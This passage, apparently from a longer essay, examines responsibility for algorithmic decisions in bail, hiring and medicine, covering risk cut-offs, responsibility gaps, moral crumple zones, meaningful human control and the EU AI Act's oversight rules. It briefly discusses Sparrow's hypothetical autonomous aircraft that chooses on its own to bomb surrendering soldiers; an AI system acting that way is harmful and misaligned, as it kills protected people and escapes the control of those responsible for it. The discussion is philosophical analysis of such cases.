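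Slavny and Parr's approach is harder to apply to software. It is easy to criticise the reasons of a manager who asked for a filter to screen out women, but there may be no such manager if the software learned the bias from old hiring records. One can still criticise a vendor who never thought to check.

To find the discrimination, an auditor would also have to compare the results of each step. If the auditor ran Maria's application again as a man's and compared only the final results, both would be rejections.

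### A risk that comes to nothing

Suppose a clerk attaches another man's criminal record to the burglary defendant's file, which raises the defendant's score from 7 to 9. The judge happens to ignore the score and releases him. The defendant never hears about the mistake, so it leaves him no worse off.

Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, defines a pure risk as one that does not lead to the harmful event and that its potential victims don't know about. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, gives the example of Beth, who drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. Beth wrongs Adam on several plausible accounts, but philosophers disagree about whether she also harms him. Stefánsson thinks a pure risk can be a harm. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, argues that risk is harmful in at most a small range of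 cases, so harmfulness cannot be what makes risk morally important.

The dispute makes little difference to the clerk's mistake. The court owed the defendant care with his file, and he would have a complaint if he found out, whether or not the risk counts as a harm. But the dispute does matter for bail calculations. Expected harm, the average harm over the possible outcomes, can guide someone who has to act before knowing what will happen, but that doesn't mean anyone has suffered it.

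### How people react to a discriminatory explanation

In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) tested how unfairness and harm affect blame, which is one kind of responsibility. In their first study, 209 people in the United States read about Taylor, a junior software developer whose job application an AI system had rejected. One group got no explanation, another read that Taylor lacked the necessary experience, and a third read that the system had rejected her because she was a woman. Participants rated the decision's fairness and harmfulness from 0 to 6, and how much blame the system, its developer and the firm using it deserved.

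Participants thought the discriminatory decision was much less fair, and they blamed the developer and the firm more for it, but not the system. The explanation about experience did not change how much they blamed anyone. The average harm rating across the groups was only 3.86, and the researchers suggest that people may have seen the rejection as a lost opportunity rather than a clear harm.

The second study, with 406 new participants, varied harm separately. Taylor was now a woman with symptoms of a heart attack, and a hospital's AI system classified her as non-critical. The explanations were again absent, ordinary or discriminatory. After waiting eight hours, she either saw a doctor and got medication or had a heart attack and died. The third study, with 538 participants, added stories about kidney failure and racial discrimination.

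The table gives partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of variation in blame that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside. Each cell gives the figure from the second study, then the figure from the third.

| Who received the blame | Type of explanation | Whether the patient died |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 2%, 0% | 2%, 4% |
| Developer | 6%, 7% | 2%, 3% |
| Hospital | 2%, 1% | 7%, 8% |

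People's blame of the developer depended more on the discriminatory explanation, while their blame of the hospital depended more on the death. Lima and colleagues suggest that this may reflect what each party controls, since developers design the system and hospitals decide how to use it. How much people blamed the system depended mostly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine.

The hospital treated both patients the same way and put both at risk, but participants blamed it less when the patient lived. Perhaps they thought that causing harm is worse than risking it, or perhaps they took the death as evidence that the system was dangerous. The study cannot separate these explanations. It also did not ask directly whether the decision was wrong. Its AI systems made decisions on their own, so the results may not apply to a judge who has the final say.

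*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, included a human decision-maker for comparison, which Lima and colleagues did not. Its eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring had over 3,900 participants from Canada, Norway and the United States, according to *We’re More Comfortable With Discrimination When It Is Done By Algorithms*. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did, and less likely to find the company legally liable. Bigman and colleagues also found that companies got less credit when an algorithm, rather than an employee, reduced inequality.

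The proposed explanation is that people think machines lack the motivation to be prejudiced. This fits another finding, that outrage was higher when male programmers at a company known for sexism had created the algorithm. But *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies, with 1,252 participants, in which people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. This conference abstract is much less detailed than the earlier work, and it concerns perceived motives rather than outrage. It makes the explanation less certain but does not show that the difference in outrage is false.

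If people do react less strongly to discrimination by software, employers and courts should not treat a lack of complaints as evidence that a tool is fair. Maria had no chance to complain anyway, because she never learned why the firm rejected her.

### The weighing inside a cut-off

The judge has to decide before she knows which harm will happen. Suppose that detaining someone who would not have committed a crime costs D, that a crime after release costs R, and that the defendant has a probability p of committing a crime if released. Detaining him then has an expected harm of (1 − p) × D, and releasing him has an expected harm of p × R. Detaining him minimises expected harm when pR is greater than (1 − p)D, which means:

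**p > D / (D + R)**

Only the ratio of D to R matters, so nobody has to put a price on either. If the burglary defendant has a 35% risk of committing a crime, three ratios give these results:

| D : R | Cut-off | Expected harm of detaining | Expected harm of releasing | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 4 | 20% | 0.65 × 1 = 0.65 | 0.35 × 4 = 1.40 | detain |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 0.65 × 1 = 0.65 | 0.35 × 1 = 0.35 | release |
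| 4 : 1 | 80% | 0.65 × 4 = 2.60 | 0.35 × 1 = 0.35 | release |

The defendant and the prediction are the same in every row. Whoever chooses the cut-off therefore makes a moral judgment about how bad wrongful detention is compared with crime, even if they think of the cut-off as a technical setting.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the weighting of harms that a rule implies. In New Mexico, about 40% of released defendants in the highest risk category had a new arrest or charge. A rule that jailed everyone in that category would minimise expected harm only if a wrongful detention were at most two-thirds as bad as the average new offence (0.40/0.60). Supporters of such a rule may not realise that it commits them to this weighting, particularly if many of the new offences are minor.

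Leaving the cut-off unstated leaves the AI to weigh the losses. Ben-Michael and colleagues asked Llama 3, a language model, to choose between cash bail and release for the defendants in their Wisconsin trial. The prompt told it to impose bail if the risks of missed hearings and new crimes were "too high", and to release the defendant if the risk of unnecessary incarceration was too high. The prompt did not define "too high", and Llama 3 imposed needless cash bail substantially more often than the judge did.

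The ratio also affects whether the judge or the PSA makes better decisions. In interim data from 1,891 cases, Ben-Michael and colleagues could conclude that the judge alone did better than the PSA alone on missed hearings only if needless cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed hearing. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. Below these thresholds the comparison was inconclusive, and they could not conclude that the PSA alone did better at any ratio they tested, from 0.01 to 100.

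### Counting the harm to every detainee

The formula assumes that detention does no harm if the defendant would have committed a crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues make the same simplification, but it is questionable, because a defendant can lose his job and his flat whether or not he would have offended. Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, argue that American law does not permit courts to discount this harm, since they may not punish people before trial. If every detention does harm D, detaining someone reduces expected harm only when p exceeds D/R. When D is half of R, the first formula gives a cut-off of 33% and this one gives 50%, so the defendant with a 35% risk would be detained under the first and released under the second.

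Stevenson and Mayson also tried to measure the ratio by asking people how much time in jail would be as bad as being the victim of a particular crime. The median respondent thought one day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. The answers were very consistent across race, gender and class, and people who had been in jail or been victims of crime gave similar answers.

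If a month in jail is as bad as an assault, a court needs near certainty of an assault to justify a month's detention. Stevenson and Mayson cite a validation of the COMPAS risk-assessment tool in which 2.5% of the highest-risk group were arrested for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail forty people from this group for a month to prevent one such arrest. They conclude that no existing tool can identify people whose detention would be justified on these grounds.

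Imagining jail is different from being there, and arrests miss many crimes. But doubling the 2.5% to allow for unsolved crimes would still leave it far below any cut-off based on the survey. The survey also leaves out public spending and fear in the community, though Stevenson and Mayson think such losses arise on both sides. A more basic objection is that people who have probably committed a crime deserve less concern than their potential victims. Stevenson and Mayson admit that this intuition is hard to dismiss, but it conflicts with the presumption of innocence.

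### What outcomes cannot settle

A court that tried several cut-offs to find the right one would be limited in what it could learn, because it never sees what detained people would have done if released. This is known as the selective labels problem.

Suppose 100 defendants have a score of 7. Judges jail 60 of them and release 40, and 8 of those released are arrested again, a rate of 20%. The rate for all 100, if released, could be as low as 8%, if none of the jailed defendants would have been arrested, or as high as 68%, if all of them would have been. The true rate could be 35%, but it could also be below a 20% cut-off or above a 50% one.

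Judges also base release decisions partly on things that are not in the file, such as a brother in court who offers the defendant a room. A model trained only on released people therefore tends to learn the risk of people judges already considered fairly safe. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes this as answering a different question from the one the user wants answered. A developer can fill in the missing outcomes, but *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method for doing so depends on assumptions nobody can verify. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the problem is also common outside the courts. For example, a recruiter never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

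A randomised trial can recover some of the missing information. If a court shows judges the score in a random half of cases, both halves should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If judges who see the score release three fewer of these people per hundred cases, they must be imposing bail needlessly on three more, though nobody can say which three. Ben-Michael and colleagues use this reasoning to estimate how the score changes the number of needless bail decisions without knowing the total in either half.

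To decide whether the score improves decisions overall, they still have to weigh those needless bail decisions against any crimes or missed hearings prevented. Knowing every outcome would help them estimate p, but not the ratio of D to R.

### If a legislature fixes the ratio

Defenders of risk scores can accept all of this and reply that judges have always weighed liberty against safety. A judge without a score also acts on some ratio, but nobody knows what it is, and it may change when she is tired. If a legislature debates and chooses a ratio of 1 to 4, voters can object to it, and an auditor can check whether the software recommends detention when the risk is above 20% and release when it is below. Matching the ratio is then a sensible aim, because a body with the authority to set the standard has chosen it.

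This is a good reply, and a published ratio would improve on what most courts have now. American constitutional law permits detention when the government's interest in safety "outweighs" the defendant's interest in liberty, but Stevenson and Mayson note that the law does not specify how to balance the two. With a published ratio, an auditor would still have trouble checking the predicted risks of detained people, but could at least check that the software applied the agreed cut-off to them.

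A legitimate body can also choose badly. In UVA Law's podcast episode *Common Law S4 Ep 7*, Stevenson argues that the system gives far less weight to harms suffered by the people it jails than to harms that might have occurred if it had released them. That is why the survey asked respondents to imagine both being jailed and being the victim of a crime. If legislators discount the harm of detention in the same way, software that matches their ratio will repeat the mistake in every case.

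A single ratio also treats every detention as equally bad. A month in jail may do one defendant very little harm but cause another to lose custody of her children. The court could use a different D for each person, but it would need to measure D carefully. Inquest points out that a rich person can pay more to avoid a given harm than a poor one. If the court measured D by what defendants would pay to stay out of jail, a banker would get a higher cut-off than a cleaner with the same risk, so he could go home while she stayed in jail. Comparing jail directly with crime avoids this distortion, but using the median answer still imposes one weighting on people who disagree.

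The formula leaves out wrongs that are not losses. Suppose two defendants have the same risk and both spend a month in jail, but the software counted one man's religion against him. The expected harm is the same in both cases. The legislature could assign a cost to religious discrimination, but then enough prevented burglaries would justify the discrimination. If it thinks no number would, it has to prohibit the use of religion before any weighing begins.

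Some people would apply the same reasoning to preventive detention itself. They believe the state may never lock up a responsible adult solely to prevent a future crime. Stevenson and Mayson describe this view as common among thoughtful people, though contrary to current law. Changing the ratio from 1:4 to 4:1 would let the burglary defendant go home, but it would not satisfy someone who holds this view.

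## Kinds of responsibility and the responsibility gap

Suppose the judge follows the advice and jails the burglary defendant, who loses his job and his flat. Two months later, his lawyer discovers that the software counted a dismissed charge as a conviction. The correct score was 4, which would have led the software to recommend bail. When the defendant asks who is responsible, the judge says that the software misled her, the vendor says that its product only gives advice, and the county says that it followed the vendor's instructions. They may be using "responsible" in different senses.

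### What "responsible" can mean

For their bail experiments, Lima and colleagues collected eight notions of responsibility. Most come from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. Authority and power come from Michael Davis's work on the professional responsibility of engineers, and answerability also draws on the philosopher David Shoemaker.

| Kind of responsibility | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
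| Cause | The judge's action helped bring about the result | Her order put the defendant in jail |
| Task | The job is hers to do | She has to rule on bail |
| Authority | She is in charge and can delegate | She can release him, or tell a clerk to check his record first |
| Power | She has the necessary skill or knowledge | She knows how to read a criminal record |
| Obligation | She ought to make sure that something happens, whoever does it | She should make sure that nobody violates his rights |
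| Answerability | Someone can rightly ask her for reasons | She should explain why she denied bail |
| Blame or praise | She deserves a negative or positive moral response | She deserves blame if she signed the order without reading the file |
| Liability | She owes a remedy for the harm | She should pay him two months' lost wages |

A person can be responsible in one of these ways but not in others. The deputy who drove the defendant to jail helped cause his detention but doesn't deserve blame for it. The judge has to rule on bail herself, but she can meet part of her obligation to protect the defendant's rights by making sure he has a lawyer. If he sued her for lost wages, an American court would probably reject the claim, because judges there are generally immune from damages for their rulings, even bad ones. Conversely, the law sometimes makes a company pay for harm that was nobody's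 fault.

A person can be answerable for a decision even when nothing has gone wrong. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that responsibility is largely a practice of justification, in which people owe reasons to those their actions affect and should keep this in mind both before and after they act. On this view, the judge would owe the defendant an explanation even if the score had been correct. "The software told me to" would be a poor explanation because it leaves out why she had good reason to follow the software.

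### When someone deserves blame

Since Aristotle, philosophers have generally held that a person who causes harm is to blame only if they acted freely (the control condition) and understood what they were doing (the knowledge condition). *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) puts these conditions in practical terms: a person is responsible only if they know the particular facts surrounding their action, can freely form a decision, and can choose between suitable alternatives.

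Whether the judge meets the knowledge condition depends on where the mistake about the dismissed charge was visible. She should have noticed it if the police report in front of her recorded the dismissal, but she had no reasonable way to find out if only the vendor's database contained the history. Ignorance is a weaker excuse when it is a person's own fault, so a judge who never opens files can't defend herself by saying she didn't know what was in them.

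A judge would fail the control condition if a law required her to detain everyone with a score above 5. In practice, control is often a matter of degree. A judge with sixty cases to decide before lunch can examine any one of them closely, but not all of them. Van de Poel and Sand note that people commonly assume nobody can be responsible for what is beyond their control, and ask what type of control each kind of responsibility requires. Compensation plausibly requires very little control. The county could pay the defendant for a mistake that nobody could have prevented, but it would be unfair to blame anyone for it.

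### The argument for a responsibility gap

With ordinary machines, it is usually clear whom to hold responsible. In Matthias's example, someone who uses a candle in the normal way and burns down the house is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because no user could have expected it. Written or implicit instructions let users predict what a machine will do, which gives them control over it.

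Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it.
2. Having enough control requires being able to predict what the machine will do.
3. Some machines change their behaviour as they learn, so neither the maker nor the user can predict it.
4. So nobody had enough control over some of the harms these machines cause, and it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for them.
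5. Society will keep using such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

The result is a responsibility gap, in which it seems right to hold someone responsible for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. In one of Matthias's examples, an office elevator learns how people move around the building. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The elevator learns by trial and error, so its maker cannot remove every error without also stopping it from learning.

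The PSA's formula stays the same until somebody changes it, so it is not this kind of machine. A language model may not learn from each new case either, but nobody can work out its recommendations from the numbers inside it. Language models are based on neural networks, and Matthias notes that people can test how a neural network behaves but cannot simply look up what it has learned. His argument therefore applies more strongly if the county replaces its risk score with a language model.

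Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. It makes no targeting error and has its own reasons, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. If a human pilot had done this, it would be a war crime. Sparrow argues as follows:

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if, typically, nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
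2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the military about the weapon's limits, or if it learned to make choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible if the weapon really chose its own targets.
4. The weapon is not responsible, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and punishing a machine that cannot suffer makes no sense.
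5. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow defends the first premise partly on grounds of respect. He argues that soldiers owe it to their enemies to have someone accept responsibility for killing them, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who did it and why. Otherwise, he says, we treat the enemy like vermin. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to take full responsibility for them.

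The third premise is the most doubtful for current tools. Sparrow accepts that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that it is sometimes unpredictable, the officer may be responsible for its mistakes, just as an officer is responsible for artillery shells that miss their target. His argument applies only to machines that choose in some fuller sense. A risk score does not choose in that sense, and it is at least debatable whether a language model does.

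The fourth premise depends on what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that much of the debate repeats an older disagreement about reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. If being responsible means being a suitable target for resentment, it is hard to see how a risk score could qualify. If it means being able to give reasons, a language model at least appears to qualify, and the question is whether those reasons are really its own.

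### When a person has the final say

Matthias considers whether a human expert could check the machine's results and take responsibility for them. He dismisses this in a footnote, arguing that if every machine could have an expert to control it, nobody would need the machine. That may be true of the lung cancer software he is discussing, which is meant for places without an experienced pathologist. It is not true in general, because courts use risk scores even though they have judges.

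A judge who has the final say makes the decision herself, so the search for a responsible person doesn't end with a machine. But it is still unclear whether she could have known that the AI's advice was wrong, and whether she could have done better without it. Sparrow describes part of this problem using the example of a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into moving icons marked as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but relies on the icons and has only seconds to act. If the computer labels a friendly aircraft as an enemy, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible for shooting it down.

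According to Buddeberg, a human supervisor would need to understand the proposed decision, be familiar enough with how the system works, and know the moral and legal considerations that bear on the case. They would also need to be able to give those considerations proper attention and have enough time for a critical review. If nobody understands how the system reached its conclusion, the supervisor cannot justify that conclusion and can at best explain why they or others used the system.

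A judge who cannot explain why a defendant scored 7 may still be able to say that she relies on the tool because its scores have predicted arrests better than her own guesses. This is a reason for a policy of using the tool, and she may or may not be able to defend it. But it won't satisfy a defendant who says the tool made a mistake about him, especially if she could have checked his record in two minutes.

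### Three doctors

Medicine makes these differences easier to see, because people can often find out later whether the advice was correct.

Dr Amin is the only doctor on the night shift at a small rural hospital. A patient has hit his head, and software finds no bleeding on his brain scan. She isn't trained to read such scans, no radiologist is available, and the patient has only mild symptoms, so she sends him home. He dies from a bleed that the software missed. She helped cause the death and owes his family an explanation, but she does not deserve blame for missing the bleed, because she had no way to check the result and no better source of information. She would deserve blame if she had known that the software often failed on blurred scans and could see that this one was blurred.

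The family might instead hold the hospital responsible, because it left her alone with software she could not check. The hospital may have a good defence. If it could not find a radiologist for the night shift, scans would otherwise have gone unread, which might have been worse for most patients.

Dr Berg, a radiologist at a city hospital, has the scan on his screen and plenty of time to check it, but he accepts the same incorrect result without looking. His patient also dies. Berg could have known the result was wrong and done better, so he deserves blame. The software's mistake does not excuse him, because finding such mistakes is part of his job.

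His case is harder to judge if the bleed was so faint that he would have missed it even on a careful look. He was just as careless, but in that case his carelessness made no difference to whether the patient died. It seems fair to blame him for not looking, but less clearly fair to blame him for the death. He may also have been just as careless with fifty other patients, skipping their scans, but they came to no harm because their results were correct.

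Software recommends a blood thinner for one of Dr Costa's patients. He tells her that he nearly bled to death the last time he took one, which isn't in the records the software uses. She decides against the drug, and he has a stroke. Doctors later find that something else had caused the earlier bleeding and that the blood thinner would have been safe. Costa had control over the decision, she knew more of the relevant facts than the software did, and following its advice would have led to a better result. She still doesn't deserve blame, because what she could know at the time gave her a good reason to reject the advice.

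If she had rejected the advice because she dislikes computers, she would deserve blame for the same decision and the same result. A hospital that counts how often doctors override correct advice could not tell the two cases apart unless it also recorded the doctors' reasons. If it punished every such override, its doctors would soon learn to follow the software even when a patient gave them information the software lacked.

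### Replies to the gap argument

Some philosophers think existing moral ideas can deal with most supposed gaps. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer point to recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and negligence, which means failing to take the care a reasonable person would take. A drunk driver does not know whether he will hit anybody, or whom, but this does not excuse him. Similarly, a county that buys software without checking whether it can tell a conviction from a dismissed charge may deserve blame for the burglary defendant's two months in jail, even if nobody there could have predicted that he would be the victim.

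This reply challenges Matthias's claim about prediction. He says statistics cannot solve the problem, since knowing that 97% of elevators work almost perfectly does not guarantee that a particular machine won't make an error. But blame does not require a guarantee. If a vendor knows that its software gives seriously wrong advice in 3% of cases and does nothing to help judges catch those cases, it knows enough to be at fault.

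If everybody took reasonable care and something still went wrong, the harm was an accident, and nobody deserves blame. On this view, there is no gap, because nobody had to be responsible in the first place. Matthias himself accepts this result in another case, in which a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. He says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost. The executive's missed meeting seems no more troubling than this.

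People who think there is a responsibility gap can reply that some harms are out of proportion to the faults behind them. If a programmer forgot one test, a clerk skipped one check and a judge read one page too quickly, each may deserve only a little blame, even though an innocent man spent two months in jail. Large organisations have long had this problem, and software adds to the number of people involved. Sparrow's bombing case gives a different reason for dissatisfaction, because calling the killing of surrendering soldiers an accident seems to leave something out. That reaction makes most sense if the aircraft really acted for reasons, which is the most speculative part of his example.

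Contrary to Matthias, Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI produces an abundance of responsibility. The developer, the county and the judge could all be responsible for the burglary defendant's detention, in different ways and to different degrees. The difficulty would then be practical, because each could blame the others. Schulzke suggests in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that armies can already deal with this through the chain of command, which distributes responsibility among people at different ranks. Courts have a similar hierarchy for their own staff but less authority over a vendor's engineers.

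Another proposal, from Champagne and Tonkens in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, is that a person of sufficiently high standing could volunteer to accept "blank check" responsibility for what autonomous machines do. A chief judge could likewise announce that she will answer for every decision made with the county's software. This would give defendants someone to question and might lead her to test the software more carefully. She could promise to explain any mistake, apologise for it, or even resign over it. It is less clear that this would make her deserve blame for a mistake she could not have found, because blame depends on what she did wrong.

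Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a special responsibility gap. Lima and colleagues trace such doubts to the belief that moral institutions are flexible enough to deal with new technology. This seems right over the long term, since societies have learned to hold companies responsible for things that no single employee did. But adapting may take decades, and a defendant who is in jail now needs to know where to complain.

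### The moral crumple zone

Besides the danger that nobody will take the blame, there is a danger that the wrong person will. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, a human with little control can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company that made it.

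*Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) quotes a Council of Europe study in which the legal scholar Karen Yeung uses the same idea. Yeung warns that people who supervise AI systems may be reluctant to intervene, and that developers and organisations can then make them scapegoats, "largely totemic humans whose central role becomes soaking up fault".

In the burglary case, the contract might state that the judge makes every final decision and that the vendor accepts no responsibility for how she uses the score. If the county gives her four minutes per case and no way to see what went into a score, that clause mainly protects the vendor. She appears to have full control because her signature is on the order. Newspapers can name her, but few readers would recognise the name of the engineer who wrote the code that imports court records.

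Dr Amin would also be in a moral crumple zone if the hospital suspended her for the missed bleed and kept using the software without changing anything. Dr Berg would not be in one, even if he claimed to be, because he had the time, training and information to find the mistake. The term applies only when blame exceeds what a person could know and control, so "I was only the human in the loop" is not always a good excuse.

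Albright's analysis of Kentucky suggested that judges can also use advice to deflect blame. A judge who overrides the advice has no such protection, so if she expects to be blamed for every override that goes wrong, she has a reason to follow the software even when she has good grounds to disagree. Experiments can investigate how the public divides blame, but that division may differ from what people deserve.

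### Meaningful human control

One response to both worries is to ask what kind of control would make it fair to hold people responsible. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, a phrase already common in debates about autonomous weapons.

The tracking condition requires the whole system, including the people who use it, to respond to the relevant facts and human reasons. A model that recommends jail for the woman from the closed factory because she is unemployed fails to respond to her perfect attendance. The court as a whole could still meet the condition if the judge reliably notices and corrects such recommendations.

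The tracing condition requires that the system's behaviour be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects. This is harder to meet than it sounds. When a county uses a model to advise judges on bail, for example, the vendor's engineer may know that the model relies heavily on employment but not know that it is used for bail. The county official who bought it may know its purpose but never have asked how it works. The judge may know she is responsible for her decisions but have little understanding of the model.

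This account explains why putting a person at the end of the process is not enough for meaningful control. A judge who clicks "approve" sixty times a morning has very little control over the decisions, despite formally making them. Meaningful control also does not require a person to make every choice directly. An automatic rule that releases everyone charged with a minor offence could meet both conditions if it responded to the right reasons and the people who wrote it understood its effects.

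The account leaves some difficult questions open. Tracking requires deciding whose reasons are relevant, and the defendant and the shopkeeper may disagree about that. A court also has to test whether the system responds to those reasons, which is as hard as testing a model for moral competence. And tracing could lead to someone who understands the system but has no power to change it. If a junior engineer warned her manager about the dismissed charges and the manager ignored her, her understanding of the problem is not a reason to blame her.

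### Real choices and pseudo-choices

An interface can make a person appear to have control when they do not. Suppose the judge's screen offers her two buttons, "detain" and "request manual review". A review takes three weeks, and the defendant stays in jail until it is finished, so he loses his job whichever button she presses. She has a pseudo-choice, because neither option lets her prevent the harm.

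*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an argument by Sterz and colleagues (2024) that oversight based on pseudo-choices is neither effective nor morally responsible, and should not satisfy legal requirements such as those in the EU's AI Act. The argument follows from the control condition. A person who could not have prevented a harm is not to blame for failing to prevent it, so adding such a person to the process does not provide someone who is responsible for the harm.

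Designers can have legitimate reasons to remove options. If a delivery drone is about to crash, showing its supervisor only the actions that might save it could prevent an accident. Faas and colleagues call this a dilemma, because restricting choice can make a system safer while undermining the responsibility the supervisor was there to provide. In their drone simulation, people felt less responsible when the software left them only one action to select.

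They also argue that if the software left the supervisor a choice between one suitable action and one unsuitable one, oversight would be ineffective and it would be unreasonable to hold the supervisor responsible. This goes too far, because a doctor who can easily tell that one of two remaining drugs would kill the patient is to blame if she picks it. The number of options matters less than whether the person can recognise a good one and has time to choose it.

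Many real cases are less clear than the two-button screen. A court might let the judge override the software but require a two-page explanation each time. This is not strictly a pseudo-choice, because she can still prevent the harm. But if she has sixty cases to decide in a morning, she can't write many explanations, and the court should expect her to follow some bad advice as a result. Also requiring a short explanation when she follows the advice would at least avoid favouring the software.

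### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its high-risk category includes software that ranks job applicants or helps judges apply the law to the facts of a case. The Act would not cover the county's bail software unless that software had some connection to the EU, but it shows how lawmakers have tried to define useful human oversight.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

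- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is not working properly;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency that the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 26 separately requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, these duties resemble the knowledge and control conditions. For example, a judge must be able to interpret a score to meet the knowledge condition and to override it to meet the control condition.

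Article 14 does not specify how much time a judge needs for each case, or how often she should disagree with the software. A provider could comply on paper by adding an override button that nobody has time to use. Regulators and courts could interpret "effective" oversight to exclude such a button, and the argument about pseudo-choices is a good reason to do so. The article also does not settle who deserves blame after a mistake. A recruiter may have had all the required training and still had no way to spot a particular error.

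The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and the courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

### Whether a human must own a correct decision

All the cases so far involve some mistake or harm. Susienka argues that something can be missing even when an AI system makes the decision that human experts would have made. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

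1. Every person deserves recognition respect, a term from the philosopher Stephen Darwall for the respect we owe people simply because they are human moral agents.
2. When a decision could change someone's life, this respect requires somebody to bear its moral weight. That person must appreciate what the decision means for this particular life, endorse it as their own and take responsibility for it.
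3. Only a moral agent can do this, and AI systems are not moral agents of the right kind.
4. So leaving such a decision to an AI system denies the affected person respect, even if the decision is correct.

Susienka thinks the argument is strongest where the decision-maker already has duties to the affected person, as judges and doctors do. She also thinks that handing over such decisions harms the people who do it, because they lose the habit of taking responsibility for their society. A judge who has to send people to jail herself may come to wonder whether the law is too harsh, but if software applied the law correctly in her place, nobody would have that occasion to question it.

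She writes in her abstract that leaving some decisions to a non-human would itself be an injustice. In the article, she is more cautious. She writes that doing so risks degrading human dignity, accepts that an AI decision may sometimes be the best option overall, and leaves the public to decide where people should have a right to a human decision.

A judge can use advice and still meet Susienka's standard. If she reads the file, considers the score, listens to the defendant and then tells him that she is denying bail and why, she has made the decision her own, even if the score convinced her. A judge who only reads out the recommendation has not, although she also had the final say. The standard is therefore about how the judge decides, and a judge who uses no software would also fail it if she set bail from a printed list without considering the defendant.

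The second premise may not describe real courts. If judges are usually distracted and decide bail in a few minutes, replacing them with software would take away little recognition. Susienka can reply that these judges are failing in their duty and that courts should give them more time. This is a fair reply, but it makes the case for a human decision depend partly on reforms that may never happen.

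Susienka also objects that an AI system judges people by their postcode or by statistics about others, when they deserve to be judged on their own case. She even says that probability gives us no information about any individual case, which is too strong. If 40% of similar defendants are arrested again, that is evidence about the burglary defendant, though not proof. Human judges also rely on what they remember about similar people. A better version of the objection is that the defendant is entitled to have somebody consider the facts that set him apart, such as his brother's offer of a room.

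The most serious objection is that affected people may care more about avoiding errors than about who makes the decision. Imagine 1,000 defendants who would all stay out of trouble if released. A judge would wrongly jail 200 of them, and software deciding alone would jail 150. Each defendant would have a 20% chance of going to jail with the judge and a 15% chance with the software, so many would choose the software. Keeping the judge would send fifty more people to jail, and it would be odd to justify that as a way of respecting them.

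Susienka partly accepts this. She says some people may prefer an AI decision, for example if human officials have repeatedly treated them unfairly, and she does not think we should necessarily deny them one. She adds that a society where people have such preferences should ask why they trust each other so little. Her concession makes the human decision look more like a right that people can give up than a duty that courts must always impose on them. But one defendant's choice cannot settle her other concern, that citizens who stop making such decisions will lose some of their sense of responsibility.

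The objection is strongest where people can check what counts as an error. A patient with a head injury should want the most accurate reading of the scan, whoever or whatever produces it. He may still want to discuss with a doctor whether to operate, because that depends on what he fears and how he wants to live. In bail cases, software that makes fewer errors under the county's weighting of harms might make more under the defendant's.

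A judge can sometimes give defendants both accuracy and recognition by taking responsibility for following a tool she has good evidence to trust. But she can't do this in every case if she insists on forming her own view, because she will sometimes override the tool. The bail studies conflict on whether such overrides make decisions better or worse.

Courts could let defendants choose between a judge and the software, but the choice would be real only if both were available at the same time. If the software could decide today and the judge had no free slot for three weeks, the burglary defendant would probably choose the software to keep his job, whatever he thought about respect.

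## How moral judgments are measured in experiments

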